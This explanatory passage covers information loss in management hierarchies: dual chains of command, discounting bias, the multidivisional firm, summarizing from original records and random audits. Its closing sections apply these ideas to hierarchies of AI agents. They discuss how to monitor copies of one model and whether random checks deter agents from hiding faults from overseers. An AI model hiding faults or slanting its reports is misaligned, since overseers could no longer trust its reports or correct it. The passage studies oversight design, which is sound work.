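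In the company with 10,000 workers, a second chain of managers would cost another $95 million a year in wages. If the two chains together raise cumulative control from 66 to 88 percent, profit rises from $61 million to about $191 million. If both chains soften the same orders in the same way, control stays at 66 percent and the company runs a $34 million loss. In practice, the two chains may also give conflicting orders, so a crew told to wait by the inspector and to pour by the site manager needs a rule about whom to obey.

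*Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* recommends dual hierarchies and cadres for small organizations and those with high turnover, and mentoring and cadres for large organizations and those with low turnover. The advice about turnover makes sense if mentoring works by teaching subordinates what their superiors want, because a new recruit takes years to learn how a superior thinks but can fill a post in a second chain of command at once. A well-mentored site manager can correctly interpret a vague order about winter foundations, so mentoring reduces the loss in orders even if nobody writes them more clearly. Mentoring offers less protection against slanted reports, and in Tirole's model close ties between a supervisor and his workers allow them to hide faults from the owner.

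Evans also concludes that where one unit's work depends on another's, an organization needs uniformly high control. If the foundation, the columns and the roof each follow the plan 90 percent of the time, the whole building follows it only 73 percent of the time, and perfect control of the roof crew would raise that only to 81 percent. His conclusions come from simulations, so they depend on how much each arrangement improves a link in practice.

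### Discounting a slant and preventing changes

Downs's 1967 book adds two remedies: discounting reports for their senders' known biases, and using messages that nobody can alter in transit.

Discounting, in which managers correct for the slant they expect in a report, reduces only bias that everyone shares. If everyone rounds progress up by 2 points and every manager knows it, each can subtract 2 points from the figure she receives before adding her own 2. The bias then stays at 2 points for any number of links, instead of reaching 12 after six. But each manager who reports honestly makes the final estimate 2 points too low, because her superior subtracts a slant that isn't there. Honest managers then have a reason to start rounding up. Similarly, a chief executive who wants $100,000 in savings can demand $152,000, expecting each of four links to pass on 90 percent of what it receives, but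 any division that takes the demand literally will cut too much. Discounting also can't recover information that a report left out, such as the frost.

Making messages unalterable prevents intermediaries from adding copying errors or slant. The laboratory could put its sheets in a file that managers can comment on but not edit. A digital signature, a code that depends on both the text and a secret key, would reveal any later change. This takes little effort per message, but since nobody shortens the messages, the person at the end has to read everything. The method therefore suits short, standard messages, such as a fixed code meaning "structural danger, work stopped". The site manager still decides whether three weak cores warrant that code or the one for "routine retest", so the bottom layer now has all the freedom to slant the message.

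### The multidivisional firm

Another approach is to organize work so that top managers need to know less. Williamson, who took this idea from the business historian Alfred Chandler, describes in *Microanalytic Business History* how large American companies moved from a unitary form to a multidivisional form. A unitary firm has one department for each function, such as production or sales. In a multidivisional firm, each division handles a product, brand or region and runs its own operations, mainly as a profit center. A general office, with senior executives and large advisory and financial staffs, monitors the divisions' performance, allocates money among them and plans strategy.

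Williamson argues that the multidivisional form corrects two faults of large unitary firms. The volume and complexity of decisions overwhelmed top managers, and the heads of functional departments sometimes pursued their departments' goals at the expense of the firm's. In the construction company, if purchasing and building were separate departments all the way up, only the chief executive could settle a dispute between them about cement. The problem would travel up four links and the decision down four, and if each link preserved 90 percent of the information, 43 percent would survive. In a multidivisional company, a division head could settle the dispute one link lower, and 53 percent would survive. A division head who answers for the division's whole profit also has less reason to favor purchasing over building.

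The general office distinguishes this design from a holding company, which also has divisions but can do little to monitor them. Williamson compares the multidivisional firm to a miniature capital market because it moves cash to the divisions with the highest returns. The costs include the general office's salaries and any duplication among divisions that each buy their own cement. Division heads also compete for the same money, which gives them a reason to slant their plans. Williamson warned that business records mainly cover successful innovations, so histories of firms that adopted the design may make it look more reliable than it is.

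### Why totals travel better than descriptions

A general office can monitor divisions with a few figures because results are easier to pass up a chain than descriptions of conduct. If every site reports how many foundations it finished, managers at each level can add the numbers they receive, and the final total will be the same however many layers there are. Descriptions have to be summarized at each level, and a summary of summaries differs from a summary of the original reports because each writer chose what to leave out without knowing what the next reader would need.

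Output totals need no interpretation if everyone counts the same thing. Their random errors partly cancel, and an outsider can check some totals against bank statements or customers' payments. Conduct is harder to report because its meaning depends on the circumstances. "The crew covered the concrete" may describe good practice or a mistake, depending on the temperature, the blankets and the hour. These differences help explain why, in the questionnaire study, output control passed between levels with less loss than behavior control.

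The same simplicity means that output measures don't show how people achieved a result or whether they caused harm that has not yet appeared. Suppose a site manager saves $20,000 by skipping new cores, which leaves a 5 percent chance that the foundation will need a $2 million repair at some time in the next twenty years. The expected loss is $100,000, but the chance that the repair will appear in this year's accounts is about one in 400, so the division's profit almost certainly rises. If the head office rewards that profit, it encourages managers to take risks that it wants to prevent.

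A figure can also reach the top unchanged and still be wrong. "Ninety percent complete" is a judgment, though it looks like a count, and the person making it may benefit from a high number. Stockfisch argued in a RAND report on American defense management that information would not improve until people recognized how its quality depends on the incentives of those who produce it. Output measures therefore reduce omissions and copying errors as information moves up the hierarchy, but they do not remove bias from the original entry.

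### Writing from the record

Managers can also avoid inheriting one another's omissions by writing from the original evidence. Liu recommends that whoever summarizes unfinished work rewrite the summary from the record each time rather than build on the last one. This rule recovered most of the relay's loss for the two stronger models. In the ten games where gpt-6.1-sol had lost most, it also raised the share of a game's facts in that model's notes from 24 to 47 percent. Many agent programs instead keep a running summary and add new events to it.

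Liu's record contained the screens that an agent saw and the actions it took, but not its reasoning. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) studies a method of shortening an agent's memory that similarly removes the reasoning from completed steps but leaves the actions, tool records and observations unchanged. Keeping the observations lets a later reader reach a new conclusion about them, but nobody can recover the pouring temperature from the conclusion that the pour was normal.

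Omissions and slants don't compound when each writer summarizes the original record instead of the previous summary, because each summary then contains only its own writer's faults. If every writer rounds progress up by 2 points, the sixth summary is 2 points too high instead of 12. This rule doesn't prevent a single writer from leaving something out, and it doesn't help if the record is incomplete or false.

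The drawback is the extra reading. In Liu's chains of eight, the writers who used the record had to read 36 lives in total instead of 8. Suppose 10,000 workers write a page each and every manager has 10 direct subordinates. If managers read only a one-page report from each direct subordinate, they read 11,110 pages in total. If they read all the original pages from below, the total is 40,000, and the chief executive has to read 10,000 of them. At 100 pages a day, only the two lowest layers of managers could finish in a day.

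Managers higher up can trace some of the information themselves if every statement carries a reference to its source. Lecture slides on coordinating agents from the University of Texas at Austin give a sample instruction in which one agent asks another to find out why a PDF is out of date. The second agent has to return the cause, the file and line that serve as evidence, and one minimal fix. With such references, a chief executive could open the laboratory sheet behind a doubtful sentence without sending a question down through the managers. References can't help with information that the report leaves out.

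### Random checks

Somebody has to read records that nobody has recommended to find what the summaries leave out. If 1 percent of records contain a fault, a random sample of 100 has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one faulty record, and a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance.

This result is nearly the same whether the 100 random records come from 30,000 or 300,000, whereas a reader who tries to cover everything falls behind as output grows. Sampling detects common faults but will probably miss a unique one. If one foundation in 30,000 is dangerous, a sample of 100 has one chance in 300 of including it. The reader also has to recognize the fault. If 1 percent of records are faulty and the reader notices only half of the faulty ones they read, they will find at least one in a sample of 100 about 39 percent of the time.

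Random selection prevents people with an interest in the result from choosing the sample. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) notes that agencies rarely check officials' cases at random and usually look for signs of error first, often relying on the people the officials serve to report them. That finds more faults per case opened, but it can miss faults those people can't see, such as bad concrete in a house. An organization that investigates only complaints also can't tell how many faults go unreported. It could estimate this by spending part of its reading time on randomly chosen records.

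Random checks can also change people's behavior, as unannounced visits do in Calvo and Wellisz's model. The penalty must be large enough to offset the small chance of being caught. If the company checks one record in 300, a manager who saves $1,000 by hiding a fault comes out ahead on average unless the penalty for being caught is at least $300,000. Dismissal might cost a manager that much, though no company could collect that amount as a fine.

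### Designs for agents that resemble one another

Redundant channels and dual hierarchies work only if reporters fail at different times, and copies of one language model often make the same mistakes. If failures in two chains of copies had a correlation of 0.9, about what Fortuna and Bertalanič measured for numerical estimates, adding the second chain would raise the chance that a warning arrives only from 59 to 61 percent. Copies might differ more in what they drop from a report than in what they estimate, but designers shouldn't assume so.

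A second chain of identical agents can still help if it uses different evidence. If one agent reads the laboratory sheets and another reads temperature sensors in the concrete, a misleading sheet would fool only the first. The UT Austin slides call giving agents separate working texts "an information design choice, not a magic quality multiplier". Agents with separate texts still rely on the same evidence if they all read the same pouring log.

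Correcting for slant in reports is easier when the reporters are alike, as copies of one AI model are. A company can have the model write reports whose correct content is already known, measure the average slant, and subtract it from every copy's reports. With human managers, it would have to measure each person's slant separately. This correction removes only the average slant, so errors that vary from report to report remain.

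The other designs don't depend on differences between reporters, and agents make some of them easier to use. Software can forward a file unchanged and add up totals without a model rewriting anything. Writing from the record takes computation instead of days of a manager's time, as long as the record fits in the model's context window. An agent with no career to protect has no reason to resent its subordinates having a direct line to the top, but agents can also flood that line more easily because writing another message takes them almost no effort.

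Random checks also work in hierarchies of AI agents if a person reads the sample, or a model whose mistakes differ from those of the agents it checks. Suppose a copy of the reporting model would overlook nine faults in ten because it misreads the records in the same way. If it read 100 records and 1 percent were faulty, it would find a fault only about 10 percent of the time. Whether the checks also deter agents from hiding faults depends on how training has shaped the agents' response to being caught.
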